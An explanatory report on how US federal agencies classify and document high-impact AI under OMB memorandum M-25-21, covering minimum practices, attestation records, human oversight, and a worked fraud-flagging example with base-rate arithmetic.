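# Human oversight attestation and documented risk management for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

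## The federal rules on high-impact AI and what attestation means in them

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in work on benefits, medical care, law enforcement and immigration. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency spending and management, classes a use of AI as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights, safety or access to services. The agency must then test the system, document its risks, have an official sign off on them and ensure that people can oversee the system. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026).

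The rules are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum to agency heads from OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025). It gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses of AI met a set of minimum practices. If a use falls short, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

### What a fraud-flagging tool needs before it runs

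Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores claims and flags some as possibly fraudulent. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026), House subcommittee testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that good data and skilled staff are essential if AI is to help against fraud. Under M-25-21, the agency needs much more than good data and skilled staff.

OMB lists fraud detection in government services among the uses of AI it presumes to be high-impact, provided the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. If the agency's officials think their tool falls outside the definition, one of them must put that finding in writing and notify the Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of AI across the agency. Otherwise the agency tests the tool and prepares a plan for reducing the risks. If it has no access to the vendor's code, model or data, it must test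 the tool another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by sending the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.

Next, the agency must complete a written AI impact assessment before deployment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool checks the assessment for gaps. The official who will be accountable for the remaining risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.

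The claims examiners who work from the AI tool's flags need training on it, and someone has to be able to step in when it goes wrong. The agency needs a way to notice if the tool gets worse as the claims change. A claimant who loses a payment because of a flag should be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. The computer system that hosts the tool also needs an authorization to operate, the ordinary security approval for federal information systems. The agency needs this approval in addition to accepting the AI's risks, which the approval does not cover.

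### Where the rules came from

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy use of AI in government and required agencies to inventory their AI uses. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month. It requires OMB to issue guidance on AI and agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 then put the yearly inventory into statute. OMB itself chose the safeguards that a risky use must have. Neither act lists them, so a new administration could rewrite them by memorandum.

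OMB issued its earlier rules in March 2024, under President Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), memorandum M-24-10, created two classes of AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and set minimum practices for both. It also required a Chief AI Officer in every agency and a governance board in each large one.

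Vought's memorandum replaced Young's on 3 April 2025. It merged the two classes into the single high-impact class but kept the officers, the boards, the inventories and the possibility of waivers. It also lightened some of the supervision, dropping Young's requirement that the full governance board meet at least twice a year and the suggestion that the agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) have a seat on it.

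M-25-21 remains the governing text in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes it and shows no title that amends or replaces it. Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, was still applying the memorandum's high-impact category in August 2026. OMB has also added to the rules. Its memorandum on buying large language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), advises agencies to check even free, open-source models against M-25-21 before using them.

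Since an executive order of September 2026, some agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order changes only the name, because it uses an existing statutory definition. The Social Security Administration now has an "SI compliance plan" on its website and cites M-25-21 as the reason for it.

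### The seven minimum practices

Every high-impact use must meet these, unless the agency has a waiver or is running a limited pilot:

1. **Pre-deployment testing:** test the AI against the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. **AI impact assessment:** complete a written assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
3. **Ongoing monitoring:** watch for falling performance, security problems and harm to privacy or civil rights.
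4. **Training:** train and assess the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. **Human oversight:** ensure oversight, intervention and accountability that suit a high-impact use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies and appeals:** give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. **Feedback:** let end users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they send in.

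Some of these requirements are worded more firmly than others. Testing before deployment and the impact assessment are required without qualification. Periodic human review during monitoring is required only "where feasible", and the clauses on fail-safes, appeals and feedback are similarly qualified. Human oversight is mandatory, but it only has to be "suitable", and the agency decides what is suitable.

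### Who does what

OMB writes the rules and collects the reports. It issues instructions for the inventory, provides templates for the compliance plans, chairs a council of Chief AI Officers and can ask to see an agency's findings that a use is not high-impact. The agency, rather than OMB, decides whether to approve an individual use.

Most of the work there falls to the Chief AI Officer, who sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses, keeps the central record of them, arranges for independent review and oversees compliance. The officer can overrule a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact, and only the officer may grant a waiver. The officer must also promote AI throughout the agency. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". This arrangement is awkward because the person who advocates adoption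 also enforces the conditions on it.

The governance board includes the officials responsible for technology, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The board coordinates the agency's AI policy but does not sign for particular uses. Only the larger agencies, those listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, must have a board, and they had 90 days to convene it. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that more than a year after that deadline, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, a listed agency, told the agency it needed a board and better classification of its high-impact uses.

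The official who accepts the risk may rank well below any of these people. Vought told agencies to have trained officials make the decision at the "lowest appropriate level", and encouraged them to pick someone who already answers for the program's results. For the fraud tool, that could be the manager of the claims operation. That manager knows the work and will bear the consequences, but also has a backlog to clear and a reason to want the tool running.

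### What falls outside the rules

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is a component of a national security system, which is roughly a computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons. Other policies govern those systems. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 pressed the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, although Vought encouraged them to follow the practices anyway. The Department of Defense has to apply the practices to high-impact AI outside its national security systems, but it does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

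The memorandum also excludes basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency. Software that only follows rules people have written is excluded too. A program that flags every claim with a duplicate bank account number is not AI under the memorandum, even if it stops many payments, but a simple statistical model that learns from past fraud cases is. A claimant might never know which kind of software flagged their claim.

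### Which records serve as attestation

An attestation is a recorded statement that something is true, made by an official who is accountable for it. Under M-25-21, the records that serve as "human-in-the-loop attestation" are spread over several steps of the process. M-25-21 contains no form on which an official declares that a person checks the machine's work.

| Record | Who makes it | What it states |
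|---|---|---|
| Signature | The official who accepts the risk | The use may go ahead despite its remaining risks |
| Certification | The Chief AI Officer | A pilot may go forward; or, once a year, an existing waiver is still valid |
| Determination | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | A use that OMB presumes to be high-impact does not meet the definition |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer | One or more minimum practices do not apply to this use, for stated reasons |
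| Inventory answer | The agency, in its yearly report to OMB | Whether the use is high-impact and, if so, which safeguards it has |

Certification matters most for pilots. Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that in November 2026 the Internal Revenue Service was piloting an AI tool to take over "rote" tasks for staff once a possible fraud case had been flagged. If such a use is high-impact, the pilot can run without the full set of practices only if it is small, limited in time, and certified beforehand by the Chief AI Officer. The agency must still apply the practices where it can and, where possible, let people opt in or out.

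None of the five records directly states that people oversee the system. The signature comes closest, but the official signs for the risk, and the impact assessment does not have to describe human oversight. Agencies must document how they carry out each minimum practice, including oversight, and be ready to report on it to OMB, so a record of the oversight arrangements should exist for every high-impact use. OMB has not prescribed the record's format or required anyone to sign it.

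The inventory leaves a similar gap. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine risk questions for agencies to answer about each high-impact use in full deployment. Most are multiple choice, and their topics include testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and appeals. None covers whether a person oversees the system or can stop it, so a reader has to infer that from the answers on training and the fail-safe. The public version can be shorter. In the Department of Labor inventory, the "High Impact" column contains only "No" for a tool that transcribes voicemails and recordings for claims work.

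"Attestation" also has an older meaning in federal technology policy. Two OMB memoranda on software security, M-22-18 and M-23-16, required agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they had followed secure development practices. OMB rescinded both in January 2026 (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Under M-25-21, an agency official instead vouches for the agency's use of a product, and a vendor's assurance cannot replace that official's signature.

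### Human in the loop and human on the loop

A human in the loop must act before the AI's output takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the AI act by itself and can step in. An agency could run the fraud tool either way. With a human in the loop, the tool sends a flagged claim to an examiner, and payment continues unless the examiner stops it. With a human on the loop, the tool suspends payment at once, and a supervisor monitors the suspensions and can lift any that look wrong. The second arrangement is faster and needs fewer staff, but a wrongly flagged claimant may go without money until someone notices the mistake.

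Neither phrase appears in M-25-21, and OMB does not always require a person to approve an AI's action beforehand. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for approval would be impracticable. The agency must still determine what oversight and accountability are appropriate for that mechanism. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person in the loop does not exempt a use from the rules. Whether a use is high-impact depends on how far the decision rests on the AI's output, and OPM has argued that an official's independent review can change that.

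Agency officials disagree about whether to keep a human in the loop. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called the practice "untenable" at an October 2026 conference, after cuts to staff and contracts. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the tools and networks. That would put a human on the loop at most, and it may be less than that if the agents report only after finishing the work. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping people in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences." Both were talking largely about IT and security, where a mistake may be easier to reverse than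 a stopped benefit payment, but the staff shortage Rojas described would affect a claims office too.

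## Deciding whether a use of AI is high-impact

An agency must follow the seven minimum practices only for high-impact uses of AI, so most of the paperwork depends on how it classifies each use. Because agencies classify uses rather than products, the same language model could be high-impact when it summarizes asylum interviews but not when it drafts a staff newsletter.

### The definition

Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

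- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, such as high-value property and classified information

An official therefore has to ask how much the decision depends on the AI's output and how seriously the decision affects one of these interests. For a benefits claim, the seriousness is rarely in doubt because losing a payment is clearly material, so most of the argument is about how much the decision depends on the AI.

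The definition applies to AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) points out that it does not cover recipients of federal grants. A local housing authority that runs facial recognition on grant-funded cameras does not have to decide whether that use is high-impact.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the definition of high-impact AI with the separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" classes in M-24-10, a memorandum to which Friedler, a computer scientist, had contributed. They concluded that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, although the list of protected interests no longer includes the climate or environment. They saw the merging of the two classes as part of a shift from giving individuals rights to managing risk in general. As evidence, they noted that OMB had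 dropped the requirements to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions and to let people opt out. Without notice, a claimant may never learn that there was a classification to dispute.

### The fifteen presumed categories

To save agencies from working out every case from the definition, OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- diagnosing patients, assessing their risks or choosing their treatment
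- identifying criminal suspects or using facial recognition in law enforcement
- assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the country
- deciding claims for federal benefits, or detecting fraud in them
- screening applicants for federal jobs, or deciding on pay, promotion or dismissal

A use not on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. OMB explained why it had combined a definition with a list in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, but OMB answered that the technology was changing too fast, federal work was too varied, and risk depended heavily on context. Others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, but OMB rejected tiers as less streamlined.

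Friedler and Selbst describe a questionnaire that Canadian officials fill in to produce a risk score, which places the system in one of four levels with increasingly demanding requirements. OMB's test has only two outcomes, so even a use that barely meets the definition needs all seven practices. A busy program office therefore has a strong reason to argue that its tool falls just outside the definition, where none of the practices are required.

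The list has also become shorter. Friedler and Selbst note that OMB removed election integrity and a wide range of educational uses, such as detecting cheating and deciding eligibility for student aid. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that OMB also removed the replication of a person's voice or likeness without consent. Choosing whom to audit financially, which Young had listed, is gone too. These uses may still meet the definition, but officials no longer have to give written reasons when they decide that one does not.

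M-25-21 also changed when the presumption applies. Under M-24-10, it covered any listed use in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, and the Chief AI Officer could then consider whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. In M-25-21, the list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis." Read literally, this is nearly circular, because an official who thinks a tool merely advises could conclude that the presumption never applied and write nothing down. But Vought also required a written determination whenever a use in one of the categories does not meet the definition. Under the literal reading, that requirement would rarely apply, so it is safer to assume that any use in a listed category needs either the seven practices or a written determination.

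### How an agency overcomes the presumption

M-25-21 makes it easier than M-24-10 did to take a listed use out of the high-impact class.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, who could not delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Evidence | A documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written documentation, with no set contents |
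| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | When OMB asks |
| Yearly certification that the decision is still valid | Required | Not required |
| Public summary with reasons | Required | Required |

The Chief AI Officer can overrule a determination at any time, but M-25-21 does not require the officer to approve it beforehand or have it independently checked. A determination can therefore stand simply because nobody has objected.

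M-25-21 is inconsistent about when agencies must report determinations to OMB. Its main text has the Chief AI Officer provide them on request, but the table of deadlines at the end lists them among the items agencies must report directly at least once a year.

By 3 April 2026, each agency had to publish a summary of every determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allowed, or state that it had none. This duty does not cover uses outside the fifteen categories, because an agency's decision that such a use does not meet the definition of high-impact does not count as a determination.

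### What "a principal basis" means

Neither memorandum defines "principal basis." A Just Security article about the phrase's use in M-24-10 argued that a principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. According to the article, neither OMB nor the Department of Homeland Security had publicly explained the standard, and the department applied it narrowly.

The phrase "a principal basis" supports the article's reading, because it implies that a decision can have more than one. Still, the word "principal" must exclude some influences on a decision. OMB had a wider test available when it drafted M-24-10. The 2022 White House *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on which the drafters drew heavily, covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. Friedler and Selbst note the difference in coverage. A tool with some influence on a decision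 would meet the *Blueprint*'s test more easily than OMB's.

Human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact class. But a footnote in Vought's memorandum says that AI can be part of a decision in a listed category without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. Both statements are reasonable, because an agency should not be able to avoid the rules by having someone approve whatever the AI produces, or have to compile a full risk file for a tool that hardly affects the decision.

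However, the easiest way to show that a decision does not rest on the AI is to point to the person who reviews its output. Suppose each claim that the fraud-flagging tool flags goes to an examiner. An official writes that the examiner considers the claim independently, so the flag is not a principal basis for the decision, and notifies the Chief AI Officer. M-25-21 then no longer requires the agency to train the examiners on the tool, monitor its performance, provide a fail-safe or document the human oversight that the official cited.

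If the examiners in fact accept nearly every flag, the tool was high-impact and the determination was wrong. But the agency might not find out, because it no longer has to monitor the tool or assess its operators.

### Arguments for and against the narrow reading

There are good reasons not to count every advisory tool as high-impact. Almost any software used on a case has some influence on it. Vought told agencies to keep their risk management proportionate to the risk, and in 2023 commenters complained to OMB that parts of its draft definitions could cover innocuous uses. An impact assessment for a tool that highlights keywords takes staff time that the agency could spend on a tool that scores people.

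In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, writing as OPM's Chief Information Officer, made a practical case for the narrow reading. Human resources staff who try AI risk being accused of misusing it, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring, so many do nothing. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In Starr's example, AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, but the résumé and the job requirements still determine whether the applicant qualifies, provided that the official considers the whole application.

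The opposing argument is that a tool can shape a decision long before anyone makes it. A score determines which cases a person looks at, and an examiner who opens a claim marked as possible fraud may read an ordinary discrepancy as suspicious. Young defined "automation bias" as the tendency to give too much weight to automated suggestions and to miss information that contradicts them. M-25-21's definitions do not include the term. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency is among reviewers, and an agency that simply asserts that its review is independent is assuming that the tool does not sway its reviewers.

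M-25-21 describes risks that arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, when it "silently declines to take an action", or when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. These passages explain what risk is and do not widen the definition of high-impact AI, but they make it hard to argue that an advisory tool is harmless because a person has the final word.

The narrow reading is sound on the text alone when the reviewer actually reaches a separate judgment. It is weakest for tools that sort cases, because even a careful review of a flagged claim has no effect on the claims that the tool ranked lowest.

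### OPM's advice on hiring

The fullest official account of "principal basis" comes from OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo of 27 August 2026 from its director, Scott Kupor. OPM consulted OMB on it, but the views in it are OPM's own, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Kupor concluded that four uses are generally not high-impact:

- **Drafting:** writing job announcements, position descriptions, qualification requirements and interview questions.
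- **Support for evaluating applicants:** screening résumés, checking eligibility and summarizing candidates.
- **Checks before an offer:** looking for missing documents or procedural errors in the file.
- **Program evaluation:** analyzing completed hiring in aggregate, such as how long it took.

OPM's test, which it calls "functional, not formal", is whether the official's judgment or the AI's output justifies the decision. OPM considers the official's judgment to be the justification if the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without examining the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

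OPM applies this reasoning to AI that scores or ranks applicants. In its view, a score is typically not a principal basis for a decision if an official can trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, confirm that the plan yields that score, and certify the result. If nobody can review how the AI produced the score, the use is probably high-impact, even if an official certifies the score.

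These conditions address much of the problem of unsupported claims about oversight. They require an agency to keep the source documents available to the official, record the official's own conclusions and check a sample of the AI's work for accuracy. An official also has to document the determination for the Chief AI Officer. OPM's model wording for that document commits the agency to revisit the determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. Other laws, including those on veterans' preference, privacy and disability access, still apply after a use leaves the high-impact class.

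The conditions partly conflict with the aim of faster hiring. A summary saves little time if the official still reads every application in full. Relying on the summary saves more, but the justification for the decision then begins to come from the summary. OPM allows officials to rely on the whole package, including the summary, as long as they would reach the same result from the source documents. An agency could test this by having officials decide some applications without the AI and comparing the results. OPM asks for sampling and quality assurance but does not specify such a comparison.

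Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, told Alder that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries worried that a tool could assess and recommend candidates, clearly affecting who gets the job, and still not be subject to the minimum practices. Several agencies had already used similar reasoning in their inventories for uses outside hiring, where OPM's conditions do not apply.

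### Three cases

A fraud detection tool that suspends payments by itself is high-impact. A tool that only decides which claims an examiner sees first is harder to classify. The examiner's findings may well be the basis for denying a claim, but the ranking is the only basis for selecting it for review, and the definition of high-impact covers "actions" as well as decisions. The classification should therefore depend on how selection affects the claimant. If the agency holds the payment or demands more documents during the review, the effect is material and the tool is high-impact, however careful the examiner is. A tool that ranks claims by urgency has a similar effect on the people ranked last, who wait longest. If payments continue and the claimant notices nothing, the agency can more easily defend a determination that the tool is not high-impact, but it should still put that determination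 in writing because fraud detection is a listed category.

A translation tool used in asylum interviews is high-impact. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it is for "an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action", and an asylum interview fits this description. The agency could argue that the applicant's testimony is the basis for the decision and that the tool only conveys it. But translations do not normally recommend an outcome, so this argument would exempt almost all of them and leave the category nearly empty. The agency also cannot rely on the officer's independent review, because an officer who does not speak the applicant's language cannot check the translation against the original, and a mistranslated date may look like a contradiction in the applicant's story. The agency would have a better argument if a competent interpreter were in the room.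 M-24-10 presumed live translation to be rights-impacting only when no such person was present, but M-25-21 has no such limit, so the agency would now have to make that argument in a written determination.

Suppose staff use an AI tool to find passages in policy manuals, then open the manuals and read them. This use is not high-impact because the tool only locates passages, and staff base their decision on the manuals. The use can become high-impact if staff search a claimant's medical records with the same tool. An examiner can read any relevant letter the tool finds, but if it finds nothing, the examiner may deny the claim for lack of evidence without opening the file. The failed search is then a principal basis for the denial. To prevent a related mistake in hiring, OPM does not let an AI check that finds no problems in a file replace a certification that an official is required to make.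 A benefits agency could similarly require the examiner to search the file by hand before denying a claim for missing evidence.

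## Documenting the risks before an AI system is used

When an agency classifies a use of AI as high-impact, it must compile a risk file containing the test results, the impact assessment, the reviewer's comments, the signature and, later, the monitoring records. Most of the file must exist before the system goes live. Pre-deployment testing measures how well the AI does its job, and the AI impact assessment presents those results alongside the system's purpose, costs and potential harms.

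### What the agency has to test

M-25-21 has only two sentences on testing before deployment. Vought set no passing score and named no measure of error, so each agency decides what performance is acceptable. The only hard limit, in the body of the memorandum, is that an agency must stop using the AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks.

An agency looking for a test plan could start from the list near the end of M-25-21 that explains how AI creates risks. It covers outputs that are inaccurate, unreliable or discriminatory, AI that is poorly suited to its task, and people who deliberately deceive the system. For the fraud-flagging tool, the agency can turn each of these into something to measure, such as how many honest claims the tool flags, whether it flags older claimants more often than younger ones with similar claims, and whether a fraudster could escape notice by splitting one large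 claim into two.

An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model has to test it from the outside, either through the service or with the vendor's help. For the fraud tool, staff could submit several thousand old claims with the outcomes removed and compare the tool's flags with what investigators had found. This would show how often the tool errs and on whose claims. Because the test would not show why the tool errs, the agency would have little idea how it might handle a type of claim missing from the sample.

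Sending test data to the vendor also lets the vendor tune the product to that data. M-25-21 advises agencies to check that vendors are not training their systems on the test data. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), is stricter. This companion memorandum on buying AI states that the data for an agency's independent evaluations should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in real use. An agency can follow both memoranda by giving the vendor one batch of claims and keeping another for its own tests of the service.

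Old claims are also an imperfect basis for testing a tool, because an agency usually learns that a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigated it. Undetected fraud is recorded as honest, so the test counts a correct flag on such a claim as an error and gives high scores to tools that flag the kinds of claims investigators pursued in the past. Having examiners investigate a random sample of claims before the test would reduce this problem, but it takes time and money.

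### An invented example: 100,000 benefit claims

Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. The tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any tool that searches for something rare.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
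| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged claims, or 14%, are fraudulent. About six out of seven flags fall on honest people. The tool errs on a small share of honest claims, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the wrong flags far outnumber the right ones. The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

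(fraud rate × catch rate) ÷ (fraud rate × catch rate + honest rate × wrong-flag rate)

Here that is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 0.14. The fraud rate, or base rate, matters as much as the quality of the tool. Even if the tool caught every fraudulent claim, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 1% of honest claims would raise the share to 45%, even without catching any more fraud.

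A test report can hide this result even if all its numbers are correct. The tool is right about 94,850 of the 100,000 claims, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, although software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The choice of test data can also mislead. If half the test claims were fraudulent, 94% of the flags would be correct, because there would be fewer honest claims to flag by mistake. Test data should therefore resemble the data in real use.

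The tool is still useful for choosing which claims to examine, even though only 14% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. If examiners picked 5,750 claims at random, they would expect to find about 58 fraudulent ones, so the tool makes their reviews roughly fourteen times as productive. But it should not decide whose payments to stop, because most of the claims it flags are legitimate. An agency that planned to let the tool suspend payments by itself should respond to this result by having examiners review the flagged claims while payments continue.

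The agency could also set a stricter threshold for flagging. Suppose the tool would then catch 60% of fraud and wrongly flag 1% of honest claims. It would flag 1,590 claims, 600 of them fraudulent. Nearly 4,000 fewer honest people would be wrongly flagged, but 200 more fraudulent claims would get through. Testing can't settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how the agency weighs a missed fraud against a wrongly suspected claimant. The file should show who chose the threshold and why.

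### The seven parts of the impact assessment

Vought listed seven things that every impact assessment must cover. The table continues the invented example, showing one entry that would help the official who has to decide and one that would only fill the space.

| Part | A substantive entry | An empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | The tool finds 800 of 1,000 fraudulent claims; spot checks and tips now find 300 | "The tool will make fraud detection more efficient" |
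| Data and model quality | The test used claims from the past three years, but none filed on paper; the vendor would not describe its training data | "The vendor trained the model on high-quality data" |
| Potential impacts | The tool will wrongly flag about 4,950 claimants a year; the entry gives the rate for each group, and payments continue during review | "No negative impacts, because staff review every flag" |
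| Reassessment | Staff will repeat the test every six months and before any new model version goes live | "The agency will reassess as needed" |
| Costs | License fee and about 2,900 hours of examiners' time, against money recovered from confirmed fraud | The contract price |
| Independent review | The reviewer's concerns in full, with the changes staff made in response | "Reviewed, no concerns" |
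| Risk acceptance | A signature dated after the review, with a list of the remaining risks | A signature on a standard form, dated before the review |

Under **purpose and benefit**, the agency must compare the AI with its existing process, using either specific metrics or a qualitative analysis. For example, if the present method finds 700 frauds and the tool finds 800, the tool might not be worth its cost. Because Vought accepts either kind of comparison, an agency can satisfy the wording without giving any numbers.

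The **data and model** part is the hardest to complete for a purchased product. The agency must summarize the data used in the system's design, development, training, testing and operation, explain how the data suits the purpose, and describe how it was collected and prepared. Yet elsewhere, M-25-21 only encourages agencies to document where a purchased system's data came from. If the vendor refuses to explain, the agency should record the refusal and what it did instead, rather than repeat marketing claims that an official can't evaluate. The official can then take the missing evidence into account.

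This part must also describe any information in the data about classes that federal law protects from discrimination. Without it, the agency may be unable to see whether the tool wrongly flags some groups more often than others. The tool's overall 5% rate of wrong flags could combine a 14% rate for one tenth of honest claimants with a 4% rate for the rest. The total would still be 4,950 wrong flags, but honest claimants in the smaller group would be more than three times as likely to be flagged.

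Those differences belong under **potential impacts**, where the agency documents effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties and describes its plans to reduce them. The requirement covers the effects of "using or not using" the AI, so the agency can also include losses from fraud that would otherwise go undetected. The agency should refer to any privacy impact assessment, a separate document about how a system handles personal information. Attaching that document is not enough, because a system can protect claimants' data and still flag the wrong people. If the agency lists staff review of every flag as a safeguard, it also needs evidence that the review works.

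The **reassessment** part needs to include dates, procedures and the changes that would trigger a new assessment. Vought defines a significant modification as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A modification can be significant even if the software stays the same. For example, if the agency moves the fraud tool from ranking claims to suspending payments, or starts using it in another benefits program, the old assessment no longer describes the risk.

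M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This spares staff from writing the same document twice, but similar software can carry different risks in different programs, partly because the share of correct fraud flags depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. In a program where only 0.2% of claims were fraudulent, it would flag 5,150 of every 100,000 claims, and only 160 of those flags, or 3%, would be correct.

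In the **costs** part, the agency summarizes direct costs and any expected savings. If each flag takes half an hour to review, 5,750 flags would take 2,875 hours, which the contract price does not include. Harm to claimants, such as missed rent or hours on the telephone, is not a direct cost to the agency, so it will appear in the file only if staff record it under potential impacts.

The last two parts, **independent review** and **risk acceptance**, concern the people who judge the evidence. The reviewer's job is to tell the signing official what the rest of the assessment leaves out.

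### How independent the reviewer is

M-25-21 requires only that the reviewer work in the agency and have had no part in developing the AI. It does not require technical expertise, and it does not stop the agency from choosing someone who reports to the manager who wants the tool.

When an agency buys an AI system, the condition that reviewers must not have helped develop it excludes hardly anyone at the agency. The vendor's staff developed the fraud tool, so an agency employee who chose the vendor, negotiated the contract and promised the savings could arguably still review the assessment. An agency that takes independence seriously would exclude everyone involved in buying or configuring the system, although the wording does not clearly require this.

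The reviewer's comments stay in the file and go to the official who accepts the risk. This is a safeguard because an official who has read, for example, that nobody measured the tool's errors by age group cannot later claim not to have known. But the reviewer cannot block the system, and nobody has to answer the comments or act on them. The reviewer does not have to repeat any tests and can work entirely from documents the project team wrote.

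A reviewer from inside the agency can get access to confidential claims without a new contract and knows how examiners work in practice. A claims specialist, for example, might see at once that half an hour is too little time to review a flag. But an outsider would have less to fear from giving unwelcome advice. The agency could get some of both advantages by choosing a reviewer from another of its offices, such as civil rights or program evaluation, and giving that person the raw test results.

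In the invented example, a reviewer could find most of the problems by asking what share of the test claims were fraudulent, whether "95% accurate" means that 95% of the flags are correct, and what happens to the claimant between the flag and the examiner's decision. None of these questions requires access to the vendor's model, but someone has to ask them before the official signs.

### What vendors must supply

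An agency needs the vendor's cooperation to complete much of the assessment for a purchased system, and the agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. But M-25-21 covers both existing and new AI, so an agency with an older contract may have to assess a system without any contractual right to the information it needs.

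Vought's purchasing memorandum requires the team buying the AI to make an initial determination at the planning stage, as far as practicable, of whether it is likely to have high-impact uses. A footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, while the definition in M-25-21 says "a principal basis". The footnote also adopts the meaning in M-25-21, so M-25-21's broader wording should prevail. But a team that reads only the purchasing memorandum could overlook a high-impact use and never ask the vendor for the documents.

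When practicable, the agency must tell bidders whether it plans a high-impact use or thinks one is reasonably likely. It must also tell them what documentation it will require from the winning bidder, such as the descriptive information needed to complete the impact assessment. Before choosing a winner, it must test the proposed products to the greatest extent practicable.

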